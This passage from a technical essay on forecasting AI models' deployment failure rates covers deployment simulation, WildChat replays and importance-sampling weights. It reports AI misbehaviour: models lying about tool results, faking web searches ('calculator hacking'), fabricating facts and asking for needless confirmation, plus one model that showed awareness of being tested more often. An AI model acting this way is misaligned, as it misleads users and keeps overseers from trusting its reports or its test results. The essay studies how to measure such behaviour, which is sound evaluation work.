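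Lim and Neo also measured the win rate of the original, fully real sessions against the same comparison set, and it was 43%. This is a better target than 50%, because one small group of real sessions may look slightly more or less typical than another. The gap between the continuations and their originals was 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points below the originals to 1.5 above. However, the interval is based on only ten sessions, and the judge saw each transcript's real opening along with its artificial ending. Showing the judge the same opening with both a real and an artificial ending, as OpenAI did, would have been a harder test of the auditor's work.

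Using distinguishability as a target has a drawback that the win rate doesn't measure. As critique refinement made the audits more realistic, they drifted away from the behaviour that the researchers had told the auditor to test. The drift was worst when GPT-5.5 supplied the criticism, because only about 9% of its comments took the audit's purpose into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Drift doesn't explain the gains in realism, because they persisted in the audits that still tested the intended behaviour. But real use consists mostly of harmless requests, so a tester who cares only about matching it will build a set with almost no dangerous ones.

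## The case for drawing test inputs from real traffic

A test set drawn at random from deployment traffic contains few dangerous requests, but its failure rate needs no correction. Because $p_{\text{eval}}$ equals $p_{\text{dep}}$, every density ratio is 1, and the plain average of the grades estimates the failure rate in use. The evaluator doesn't have to calibrate a classifier, and there is no risk that a few heavily weighted items will dominate the average.

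An unreleased model has no real traffic, so OpenAI tests it on inputs from the previous model's deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this method *deployment simulation* and presents it as a complement to adversarial testing.

### How the simulation works

1. *Sample prefixes.* The evaluator picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is the *prefix*, and delete the rest.
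2. *Regenerate the reply.* The new model answers the last message in each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. *Look for new problems.* An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. *Grade and forecast.* The evaluator fixes a written grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model applies it to every new reply. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
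5. *Check after release.* The evaluator applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories this way, 11 of harmful content and 9 of misaligned actions, such as lying about a tool's results. Large samples make it possible to estimate the rates of rare failures. In about 200,000 conversations, a forecast of 11.5 violent replies per 100,000 corresponds to roughly 23 failures, so the standard error is about a fifth of the rate.

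The new model writes only one reply per conversation. Any earlier replies come from the old model, and users might have responded differently to the new one. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. On 20 April, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

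In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether the production rate of a kind of harmful content would rise or fall between two models in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These were the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute these percentages to the GPT-5.4 study, but their paper's appendix shows that the 13 cases come from three launches, two of which they analysed only in retrospect. Of the four cases from GPT-5.4, the simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

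Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
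| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But its forecast for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times too low. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 would have been only about three times too low.

Overall, the simulation did no better than that assumption. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the planned statistical test found no advantage (p = 0.66). The test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed count, so common behaviours dominated the average. With the fabricated-facts category excluded, the average would have favoured the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the grader for that category is less precise than others, so some of the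 error there may come from the grading.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A safety team most needs to anticipate large changes, and a no-change forecast can never predict one. But this comparison selects categories by their outcome, which puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage. Before release, a team doesn't know which categories will change and can't tell which of the simulation's warnings to believe.

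The simulation also predicted rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as a confirmed result because they corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison, so there is little reason to suspect the researchers made them to favor it.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the old prefixes differ from the new ones, or because the simulation differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ its simulated rate on its own prefixes, and $r(5.4)$ its real rate in production. Then

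$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right is the error from the prefixes, since both of its rates use the same model and simulated environment. The second factor is the error from the environment, since both of its rates use prefixes from the same deployment. If old prefixes double the rate and the environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

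The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

The prefixes caused limited error even though they were at least 40 days older than the traffic they stood in for and contained another model's replies. This suggests that a moderate mismatch in inputs can do fairly little harm to an evaluation's accuracy. A domain classifier that compared the two sets of prefixes could have corrected only the error from that mismatch. Most of the error in calculator hacking would have remained, because the model behaved differently in the simulation even on its own deployment's prefixes. However, this evidence comes from one launch of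 one product to much the same users, so it is a weak guide to the error from a larger mismatch, such as the one between handwritten attacks and ordinary chats.

Comparing two simulations can remove some of the environment's error, provided that the environment distorts both models' rates by a similar factor. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that change to GPT-5.2's production rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, much closer to the true 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the same adjustment makes the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the true rate was 110, so the distortion isn't always similar for both models.

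OpenAI now reports changes between simulations in this way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health than for GPT-5.5. It also simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic to measure the environment's error. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned actions.

Coding agents are still difficult to simulate because their behaviour depends on files and network services that change as they work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using another model to imitate the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.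 On the tasks where neither model expressed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, though a model can suspect one without mentioning it.

### Traffic changes from week to week

Users' requests change with school terms, news events and new features, so even a perfect sample of last year's traffic gradually goes out of date. Williams and colleagues compared failure rates across weeks of the same deployment. For a typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. The change between models tended to be larger only for the most variable categories.

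Some of this variation comes from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during each deployment rather than from users. Even so, anyone comparing production rates before and after a launch can easily mistake a change in traffic for a change in the model. Running both models on the same prefixes in a simulation avoids this problem.

The researchers drew their prefixes from a long stretch of past traffic, because a longer window may cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal effects. They now think the most recent traffic might have been better. But a shorter window contains fewer conversations, which makes rare failures harder to count.

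### Public conversations as a stand-in

Outsiders can try the same method on WildChat. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 of its conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI traffic. The forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to decide a close comparison.

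The results depend on which models are included. In their blog post, Sheahan and Carroll add two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and warn that some figures therefore differ from the paper's. For misaligned actions, the average error is a factor of 3.6 in the post and 2.5 in the paper. Without access to the model's private reasoning, which outsiders rarely have, the error is 4.0 in the post and 3.1 in the paper. If the two analyses are otherwise alike, the errors for the added models must average more than a factor of 5. An outsider testing another company's model should therefore not count on the paper's lower figure.

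Sheahan and Carroll report 37-fold larger errors for six categories tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools, but this figure is hard to reconcile with their averages. The six are among only eight categories of misaligned action, so if the average over all eight is 3.6, the average over the six can't exceed about 4.5. The figure of 37 presumably uses a different measure of error. These categories were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, so the direction of the result is probably right.

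The choice of inputs may matter much less for ranking models by overall behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the auditing tool that generates artificial high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, despite their very different inputs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether both methods detect a general tendency to behave safely or Petri's scores mostly reflect everyday faults such as inventing facts. Either way, a team that only wants to know which of two models is better overall has less need to match its inputs to deployment than one that wants a failure rate.

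### What real traffic leaves out

Uniform sampling works badly for the rarest failures, some of which may be the most harmful. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a company has 10 million logged conversations, and a cheap filter marks 1% of them as risky. The company replays all 100,000 marked conversations with the new model, along with a random 100,000 of the other 9.9 million. It counts each marked conversation once and each unmarked one 99 times. If the new model fails in ten marked conversations and no unmarked ones, the estimated failure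 rate is one in a million. A uniform sample of 200,000 conversations would probably have contained no failures.

This is reweighting with weights the evaluator knows exactly, because they chose the sampling rates. They don't need to estimate density ratios, but the result still depends on the filter, since a single failure among the unmarked conversations would raise the estimate elevenfold.

No sampling scheme helps with a feature that didn't exist when users wrote the prefixes. If a new model can make payments and the old one couldn't, the logs contain few or no requests to pay anyone, so testers have to write those cases themselves. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and caution that their results don't show that the method works after a sudden change in what a model can do.

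Privacy protections also restrict the sample. OpenAI removes account identifiers and personal information and publishes only aggregate results. It also leaves out temporary chats, which people may well prefer for sensitive questions. The check after release can't reveal any bias this causes, because it uses traffic with the same exclusions. A forecast that is accurate for the filtered traffic may therefore be wrong for the product as a whole.

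Outsiders can't repeat the check because they have neither the prefixes nor the production rates. Publishing forecasts in advance makes a company easier to hold to account, and Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". But scorecards are only useful if the measurements stay comparable. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, then changed its simulation so much that it could no longer validate them fairly. It says it will prioritize such checks for future models.

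### Where a domain classifier could still help

Drawing inputs from real traffic doesn't remove every mismatch with deployment, and a domain classifier could help with the rest. Williams and colleagues don't report training one on their prefixes, so the following uses are only possibilities.

A developer could train a classifier to tell last month's prefixes from this month's. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the older replays are probably still usable. If it can, the prefixes it most confidently assigns to this month may reveal a new kind of use, which the developer can test.

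The same classifier could also update an old forecast. Suppose homework help made up 10% of the replayed conversations but 25% of last week's, and the new model misrepresents its work in 300 of every 100,000 homework replies and 100 of every 100,000 others. The unweighted forecast is 120 per 100,000. Weighting homework by 2.5 and everything else by 0.83 raises it to 150. The developer could replay last week's conversations instead, which would be simpler and more reliable if there were enough of them. But a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear only about once in a sample of 20,000 conversations, so a large older sample with modest weights could give a more precise estimate than a small recent one.

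A company could also compare WildChat with its own production traffic and publish a weight for each WildChat conversation. Outsiders could then estimate failure rates for current use without seeing private conversations. The company would first have to check that the weights don't reveal anything sensitive about its users, and outsiders would have to trust that it had calculated them properly. The company could test the weights by checking whether weighted WildChat forecasts come closer to its production failure rates than unweighted ones.

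Weighting WildChat would probably bring only a modest improvement in ordinary chat. Real OpenAI prefixes still gave an average error of 1.75, much of it from the simulated environment, so even ideal weights might not reduce WildChat's error of 2.44 much below 1.75. Agentic use has more room for improvement, but WildChat has very few agentic conversations to weight.

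## Overlap: whether the two sets share enough for weights to work

A weight changes how much an evaluation item counts, but it can't add an input that the evaluation lacks. If users ask for help with their taxes and no test prompt mentions tax, there is no item to weight more heavily. Reweighting is therefore worth trying only if the two sets have enough in common.

The *overlap condition* is that $p_{\text{eval}}(x) > 0$ wherever $p_{\text{dep}}(x) > 0$. The reverse is not required, so the evaluation set can include inputs that no user ever sends. These get a weight of zero, and their only drawback is the effort of grading them. The physicists' control and signal regions fail the condition completely, since no event belongs to both.

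Statisticians often need more than this minimum. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study comparisons between treated and untreated people. They call overlap *strict* if the probability of belonging to either group, given a person's features, always lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. For a domain classifier trained on equal samples, the upper limit means that no weight exceeds $(1-\eta)/\eta$, which is 99 if $\eta$ is 0.01. Without such a limit, rare inputs can have arbitrarily large weights, and no general guarantee about the estimate's precision is possible.

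### Inputs that the evaluation never contains

Suppose a share $u$ of deployment inputs has no counterpart in the evaluation set, and the model fails on a share $r$ of the rest. The failure rate on the uncovered inputs could be anything from 0 to 1, so

$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; R_{\text{dep}} \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u.$$

In the three-category example, the reweighted failure rate was 2.9%. If 5% of deployment were uncovered, the true rate could be anywhere between 2.8% and 7.8%. Grading more items of the existing kinds would make the 2.9% estimate more precise, but the interval would still be five points wide.

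For rare failures, a much smaller gap in coverage is enough to make the estimate useless. If the model fails on 10 of every 100,000 covered inputs and 0.1% of deployment inputs are uncovered, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 110 per 100,000, because the model could fail on all 100 uncovered inputs.

The self-normalised estimate does not show this uncertainty. It divides by the sum of the weights, so it returns $r$, as if the uncovered inputs failed as often as the others. Correct weights would average $1-u$ instead of 1, but if $u$ is 0.05, an evaluator could easily mistake the average of 0.95 for a small calibration error.

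A better way to find the gap is to run the classifier on the deployment inputs and flag those it gives almost no chance of coming from the evaluation set. These are the candidates for $u$. *Beyond IPS*, the advertising study, uses a similar definition for its "cold-start" share: the ads that a new ranking system would show but that the classifier gives less than, say, a 10% chance of coming from the old system. Lowering the threshold shrinks this share but counts more inputs with large, unreliable weights as covered. In simulations where the true share was known, even the best classifier's estimate was off by 16 percentage points on average, so an evaluator should read the flagged inputs before relying on the estimated share.

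Reading the uncovered requests may also narrow the bound. If that 5% are ordinary requests in a new language, the evaluator might argue that the model fails on them at most 20% of the time, which is its failure rate on adversarial prompts. The upper limit then drops from 7.8% to 3.8%, but this relies on the evaluator's judgment rather than on graded outcomes.

### What a weighted item is worth

Even when every kind of input is covered, uneven weights waste data. Suppose that the outcomes of all items have the same variance $\sigma^2$. An unweighted average of $m$ items has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and a weighted average has a variance of $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the *effective sample size*,

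$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 1,000 items, the three-category example has 600 adversarial prompts with a weight of 0.033 each, 300 coding requests with 1.27 and 100 advice requests with 6. The weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to about 4,080, of which the advice requests contribute 3,600. The effective sample size is therefore about 245.

The effective sample size also measures how different the two sets are. For a large sample it is close to $n/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average squared weight over the evaluation set. The *chi-squared divergence* between the sets is

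$$\chi^2 = \sum_x p_{\text{eval}}(x)\,\bigl(w(x)-1\bigr)^2 = \rho - 1,$$

because the weights average 1. It is 3.1 in the example. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove that the expected squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most $4\rho/n$ for any outcome between −1 and 1. *Importance sampling* is the general name for estimating an average under one distribution with weighted samples from another. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), practitioners widely use the effective sample size to monitor it.

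The formula doesn't account for which items fail, so it can greatly overstate the uncertainty in a safety evaluation's results. If only adversarial prompts fail, an effective sample size of 245 implies a standard error about ten times the actual one. The advice requests have large weights, but they never fail and so add almost no noise.

### How fast the required sample grows

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a different measure of how many items an evaluator needs. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

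$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\,\ln w(x),$$

which is the average logarithm of the weight over deployment inputs. They prove that a sample of roughly $e^{D}$ is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the logarithm doesn't vary much around its average. In the three-category example $D$ is 1.1 and $e^{D}$ is 3, which is no obstacle. But $D$ is in the exponent, so an increase of 2.3 multiplies the required sample by ten.

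Many small differences add up to a large $D$. The following example adapts Chatterjee and Diaconis's comparison of two binomial distributions to prompts. Suppose each prompt has 100 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a greeting, and each feature is present in 50% of evaluation inputs and 70% of deployment inputs. No single feature distinguishes the sets well, but a classifier that counts how many features are present would be right about 98% of the time. $D$ is 8.2, so the evaluator would need at least about 3,700 items.

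The estimate based on the average squared weight, $\rho$, is far larger. Agapiou and colleagues show that $\rho$ multiplies across independent features, so here it is $1.16^{100}$, or about 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that such variance-based figures often exaggerate the sample needed for good performance, but their own figure is still several times the size of a 500-prompt test.

Real features are correlated, which makes the problem less severe. For example, prompts with a greeting are more likely to contain a thank-you, so the second feature adds less to $D$. Agapiou and colleagues stress that the number of features does not in itself make importance sampling hard, and that adding features on which the sets hardly differ only slightly increases the number of samples needed. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues conclude that if strict overlap holds with many features, either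 the features are strongly correlated or the two groups have nearly the same averages on most of them.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a result for rare events, which is closer to what a safety team needs. An estimate of a rare failure rate should be accurate relative to the rate itself, since an error of 0.1 percentage points is too large when the rate is 0.01%. In this result, $D$ compares the evaluation set only with the deployment cases that fail. If only adversarial prompts fail in the three-category example, $e^{D}$ is about 8 for the evaluation set, because about one item in eight is a failure. It is 250 for a random sample of deployment inputs. An evaluation set with many attacks can therefore need far fewer items than a random sample, even though it resembles deployment much less.

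These thresholds are only orders of magnitude. To guarantee an average error of 10%, the theorem requires 10,000 times the threshold, or 83,000 evaluation items in this example. By direct calculation, about 730 evaluation items would give a standard error of 10% of the rate, while random deployment inputs would require about 25,000 for the same precision. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) aims to close the gap with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

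### Checks that can miss the problem

An evaluator doesn't know the true weights and has to judge overlap from the items at hand. If those items lack the heavily weighted kinds of input, the remaining weights look even and the overlap seems better than it is. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance of a weighted average will very probably drop below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that doesn't depend on how different the two distributions are. That size is enormous in their proof, so the result is mainly a warning in principle. They suspect that self-normalised versions of this check have the same flaw, but haven't proved it.

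They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total, which should be below about 1% on average over repeated samples. In the three-category example it is 0.6%. They also describe a case where this check fails, in which an evaluation covers 10,000 kinds of request equally and one of those kinds makes up half of deployment. A random sample of 500 evaluation items will miss that kind about 95% of the time. When it does, every item has a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 500 and the largest weight is 0.2% of the total, even though the estimate leaves out half of what users do.

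Two other checks would catch this case. The weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and a classifier run on the deployment inputs would assign half of them to deployment with near certainty.

### Why classifiers misjudge large ratios

When the two samples are the same size, moving a classifier's output from 0.99 to 0.999 raises an input's weight from 99 to 999. The evaluator needs evaluation items similar to that input to tell the two outputs apart, but has very few. Among 1,000 such inputs in the pooled data, an output of 0.99 implies ten evaluation items and 0.999 implies one.

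Training also does little to correct such an error. If the correct probability is 0.999, predicting 0.99 makes the weight wrong by a factor of ten but raises the average log loss by only 0.007. If the correct probability is 0.5, an error of the same factor raises the loss by 0.55, about 80 times as much. A training procedure that minimises the total loss will therefore mostly correct errors on inputs that both sets share. *Reweighting with Boosted Decision Trees* (Rogozhnikov, 2016) suggests this may be why classifiers in particle physics give inaccurate weights where the ratio is high.

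The problem is severe when the samples don't overlap at all. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves centred at $m$ and $-m$, whose true log ratio is a straight line with slope $2m$. If $m$ is large, every point sampled from one curve may lie to the right of every point sampled from the other. Logistic regression can then always reduce its loss by making the slope steeper, so the best fit has an infinite slope. In practice, penalizing large coefficients or stopping training early keeps the slope finite, but the weights then depend more on that setting than on the data.

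A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a poor estimate of the density ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the *density-chasm problem* in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They drew 10,000 samples each from a very narrow and a very broad bell curve, and trained a classifier with one adjustable parameter that could represent the true ratio exactly. The estimate was still far off, and exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly. In their experiments, the problem appeared when the KL divergence $D$ exceeded about 20. At that level, $e^{D}$ is nearly 500 million, so even exact weights would be little use to an evaluator.

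### What happened in physics and advertising

Rogozhnikov designed a method that looks for the regions where the weights most need to change. It is for physicists whose simulated collisions don't quite match real ones. The method builds a small decision tree that splits the events into a few large regions, and chooses the splits that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{regions}} \frac{(N_{\text{sim}}-N_{\text{real}})^2}{N_{\text{sim}}+N_{\text{real}}},$$

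where $N_{\text{sim}}$ and $N_{\text{real}}$ are the total weights of simulated and real events in a region. It then multiplies the weights of the simulated events in each region so that the totals agree, builds another tree on what mismatch remains, and repeats this many times. A region with very few simulated events still gets attention, because its mismatch adds to the sum.

He tried it on events with 11 variables and measured the mismatch in each variable by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The table gives this gap for four of the variables. "Bins" refers to the traditional method, which divides one set's count by the other's in each cell of a grid. Here the grid used only two of the variables, including the detector hits.

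| Variable | Unweighted | Bins | Ordinary classifier | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of detector hits | 0.248 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Momentum | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Quality of the decay vertex | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Decay time | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

The ordinary classifier corrected the large mismatches but introduced new ones in two variables that had matched well before. The boosted trees left no gap above 0.008. This is one data set, and its simulation was already fairly close to reality, so the result shows that better weights are possible where the sets overlap but is little evidence about sets that barely overlap.

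*Beyond IPS* tests weaker overlap in a simulator where the exact number of clicks each new ad-ranking system would get can be calculated. It compares several ways to estimate that number from the old system's logs. The simplest averages the logged clicks using weights from a domain classifier, as an evaluator does with graded failures. Another trains a model to predict clicks and applies it to the ads the new system would show. A third combines the two, using the weighted logs both to train the model and to correct its errors. The table gives the average error across 350 trials.

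| Effective sample size, as a share of the logs | Weighted average | Prediction only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 7.6% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 or more | 4.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The weighted average did worst at every level of overlap. On real traffic from Meta, its error was 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for prediction alone, but the combination again did best, with an error of 2.0%.

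An evaluator could combine the two in the same way. Let $\hat f(x)$ be a model's prediction of the chance that the tested system fails on $x$. The estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{dep}}}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{dep}} \hat f(x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{eval}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{eval}} w_i\,\bigl(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\bigr).$$

If the predictions are good, the differences in the second sum are small, so extreme weights distort the estimate less. But for deployment inputs with no counterpart in the evaluation set, the estimate relies entirely on $\hat f$, and rare safety failures are probably harder to predict than clicks.

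### Remedies and what they cost

The three-category example shows how remedies for uneven weights compare when the true failure rate, 2.9%, is known.

| Remedy | Effective sample size | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 2.9% |
| Clip the weights at 3 | 355 | 3.7% |
| Use relative density ratios as weights | 443 | 4.8% |
| Classify inputs only by whether they contain code | 970 | 12.6% |
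| Replace 100 random test items with random deployment inputs | 348 | 2.9% |
| Add 300 everyday-advice items | 724 | 2.9% |

*Clipping* replaces every weight above a limit with the limit itself. Here it makes the estimate too high, because advice requests rarely fail and now get too little weight. If the heavily weighted inputs were the ones that failed most, clipping would make the model look safer than it is. *Beyond IPS* trained a prediction model with clipped weights and found that limits of 10, 20 and 100 gave nearly the same errors. A limit of 1, which removes all upward weighting, did best when overlap was good, but was little better than no weights when overlap was poor. An evaluator can check whether the choice of limit matters by reporting the estimate for several limits.

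The *relative density ratio* compares deployment with an equal mixture of both sets,

$$\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{\tfrac12 p_{\text{dep}}(x)+\tfrac12 p_{\text{eval}}(x)},$$

and always lies between 0 and 2. With equal samples it is just twice the classifier's output. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* uses it to compare real data with the output of image generators, because the ordinary ratio is undefined where one distribution is absent and neural networks extrapolate badly there. It works well as a description of where two sets differ. As a weight on evaluation items it targets the wrong distribution, which is why the estimate in the table is 4.8%.

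This weight would be correct if half of the graded items came from deployment. More generally, if a share $\alpha$ of the graded items comes from deployment, no correct weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. Replacing a tenth of the test items with random deployment inputs therefore limits every weight to 10. In the example, this raises the effective sample size about as much as clipping does, without the bias, but someone has to run and grade those inputs.

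Rhodes and colleagues estimate the ratio itself using a chain of intermediate data sets that move gradually from one distribution to the other. Each classifier compares two neighboring data sets, which overlap a lot and are hard to tell apart. Multiplying the estimated ratios gives the ratio between the two ends. They make each intermediate example by averaging two real ones, or by taking some features from one and the rest from the other. In the experiment with two bell curves, this method's estimate was very close to the true ratio with the same 10,000 samples.

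The classifiers in a chain train on intermediate examples, but the evaluator applies all of them to real prompts. Rhodes and colleagues found no problem with this in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this mismatch can cause significant errors and proposes a single classifier that distinguishes all the distributions at once. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that chains still fail on data more complicated than MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Prompts are surely more complicated than that, and a mixture of two prompts' embeddings may not correspond to any prompt. A chain also can't create overlap. If the true weights give 1,000 items an effective sample size of 5, estimating those weights perfectly won't increase it.

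Collecting new items is the only remedy that adds information about the inputs the evaluation lacks. The evaluator can group inputs by weight, find the groups with large weights and few graded items, and collect items for those groups first. In the example, 300 more advice requests nearly triple the effective sample size and reduce the standard error from 0.77 to 0.56 percentage points. The gain can be greater for uncovered inputs. If 5% of deployment was uncovered and the model passes all of 100 inputs chosen randomly from that 5%, its failure rate on the whole 5% is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. Those inputs then add at most about 0.15 points to the overall failure rate, compared with 5 points under the earlier bound.

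*Beyond IPS* similarly proposes that advertisers rely on the logs if the cold-start share is small and run a live experiment otherwise. A safety team can't as easily give users an untested model, but it can run the model on the uncovered inputs in a simulation.

### The dilemma over feature detail

Coarser features nearly always increase overlap. Wang, Wu and Olsson (2025) use this in *Marginal Girsanov Reweighting* for simulations of molecules. They simulate under artificial forces that speed up rare changes of shape, then weight the results to recover the natural rates. Each path's weight is a product of one factor per time step, so its variance grows rapidly as the path gets longer. They replace it with the average weight of all paths that share the same start and end, which never varies more than the original weight. This averaging loses no information needed for the rates, because they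 depend only on where a path starts and ends.

When an evaluator gives the classifier only coarse features $z$, such as topic and length, each item likewise gets the average weight of all evaluation items with the same $z$. The effective sample size of a large set can't fall as a result. But the estimate is now off by

$$R_{\text{dep}} - R_{\text{coarse}} = \sum_z p_{\text{eval}}(z)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{eval}}(w, f \mid z).$$

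The covariance is zero if, among inputs with the same coarse features, those more common in deployment fail as often as the others. In the code-only version of the example, adversarial prompts and everyday advice share a group, and the low-weight prompts are the ones that fail, so the estimate is nearly ten points too high even though the effective sample size is almost perfect.

Causal inference researchers face the same dilemma. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adjusting for more features makes it more plausible that a comparison is fair, but less plausible that the groups overlap, because the features predict group membership better. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, no classifier can exceed $1-\eta$ accuracy. A domain classifier with 98% accuracy therefore rules out any $\eta$ above 0.02.

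For safety evaluations, weighting on detailed features looks hopeless. OpenAI's detector labelled about 95% of real conversations as real, but only 1.1% of transcripts in the traditional evaluation where that share was lowest. Even with weights based only on the detector's yes-or-no label, the transcripts labelled real would need a weight of 86, and 1,000 items would have an effective sample size of about 12. More detailed features could only lower that number. In a collection where the detector labelled every transcript as a test, no item represents the 95%, and the bound for uncovered inputs permits almost any failure rate.

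*Beyond IPS* tested the effect of coarser inputs by hiding more and more of the ad features from the domain classifier and repeating the estimates.

| Ad features hidden | Effective sample size, as a share of the logs | Correlation of estimated with true ratios | Error of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.47 | 5.6% |
| One third | 0.69 | 0.37 | 7.9% |
| Two thirds | 0.81 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
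| All | 1.00 | undefined | 10.5% |

With every ad feature hidden, the classifier could not distinguish the systems, so all the weights were equal. The effective sample size therefore rose to its maximum, while the error nearly doubled. The researchers could detect this loss of accuracy because the simulator gave them the true ratios, which an evaluator working with real data doesn't have.

A sensible compromise is to choose features by how well they predict failure, not how well they predict where an input came from. OpenAI's detector relied largely on formatting. If formatting doesn't affect whether the model complies with a harmful request, an evaluator can drop it and regain overlap without losing information about failures. The evaluator can partly test this on the graded evaluation items by checking whether the model fails more often on well-formatted prompts than on untidy ones about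 the same topic.

That check works only if the feature varies within the evaluation set. If every test prompt is an exam-style question and hardly any user message is, no graded item shows how the model behaves without that format. The evaluator could rewrite a few hundred prompts in the style of real users and run the model on both versions. If the failure rates differ, the evaluator has to keep the feature, and accept the poor overlap it causes, until the test includes enough prompts in the users' style.

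## When similar inputs do not bring similar behaviour

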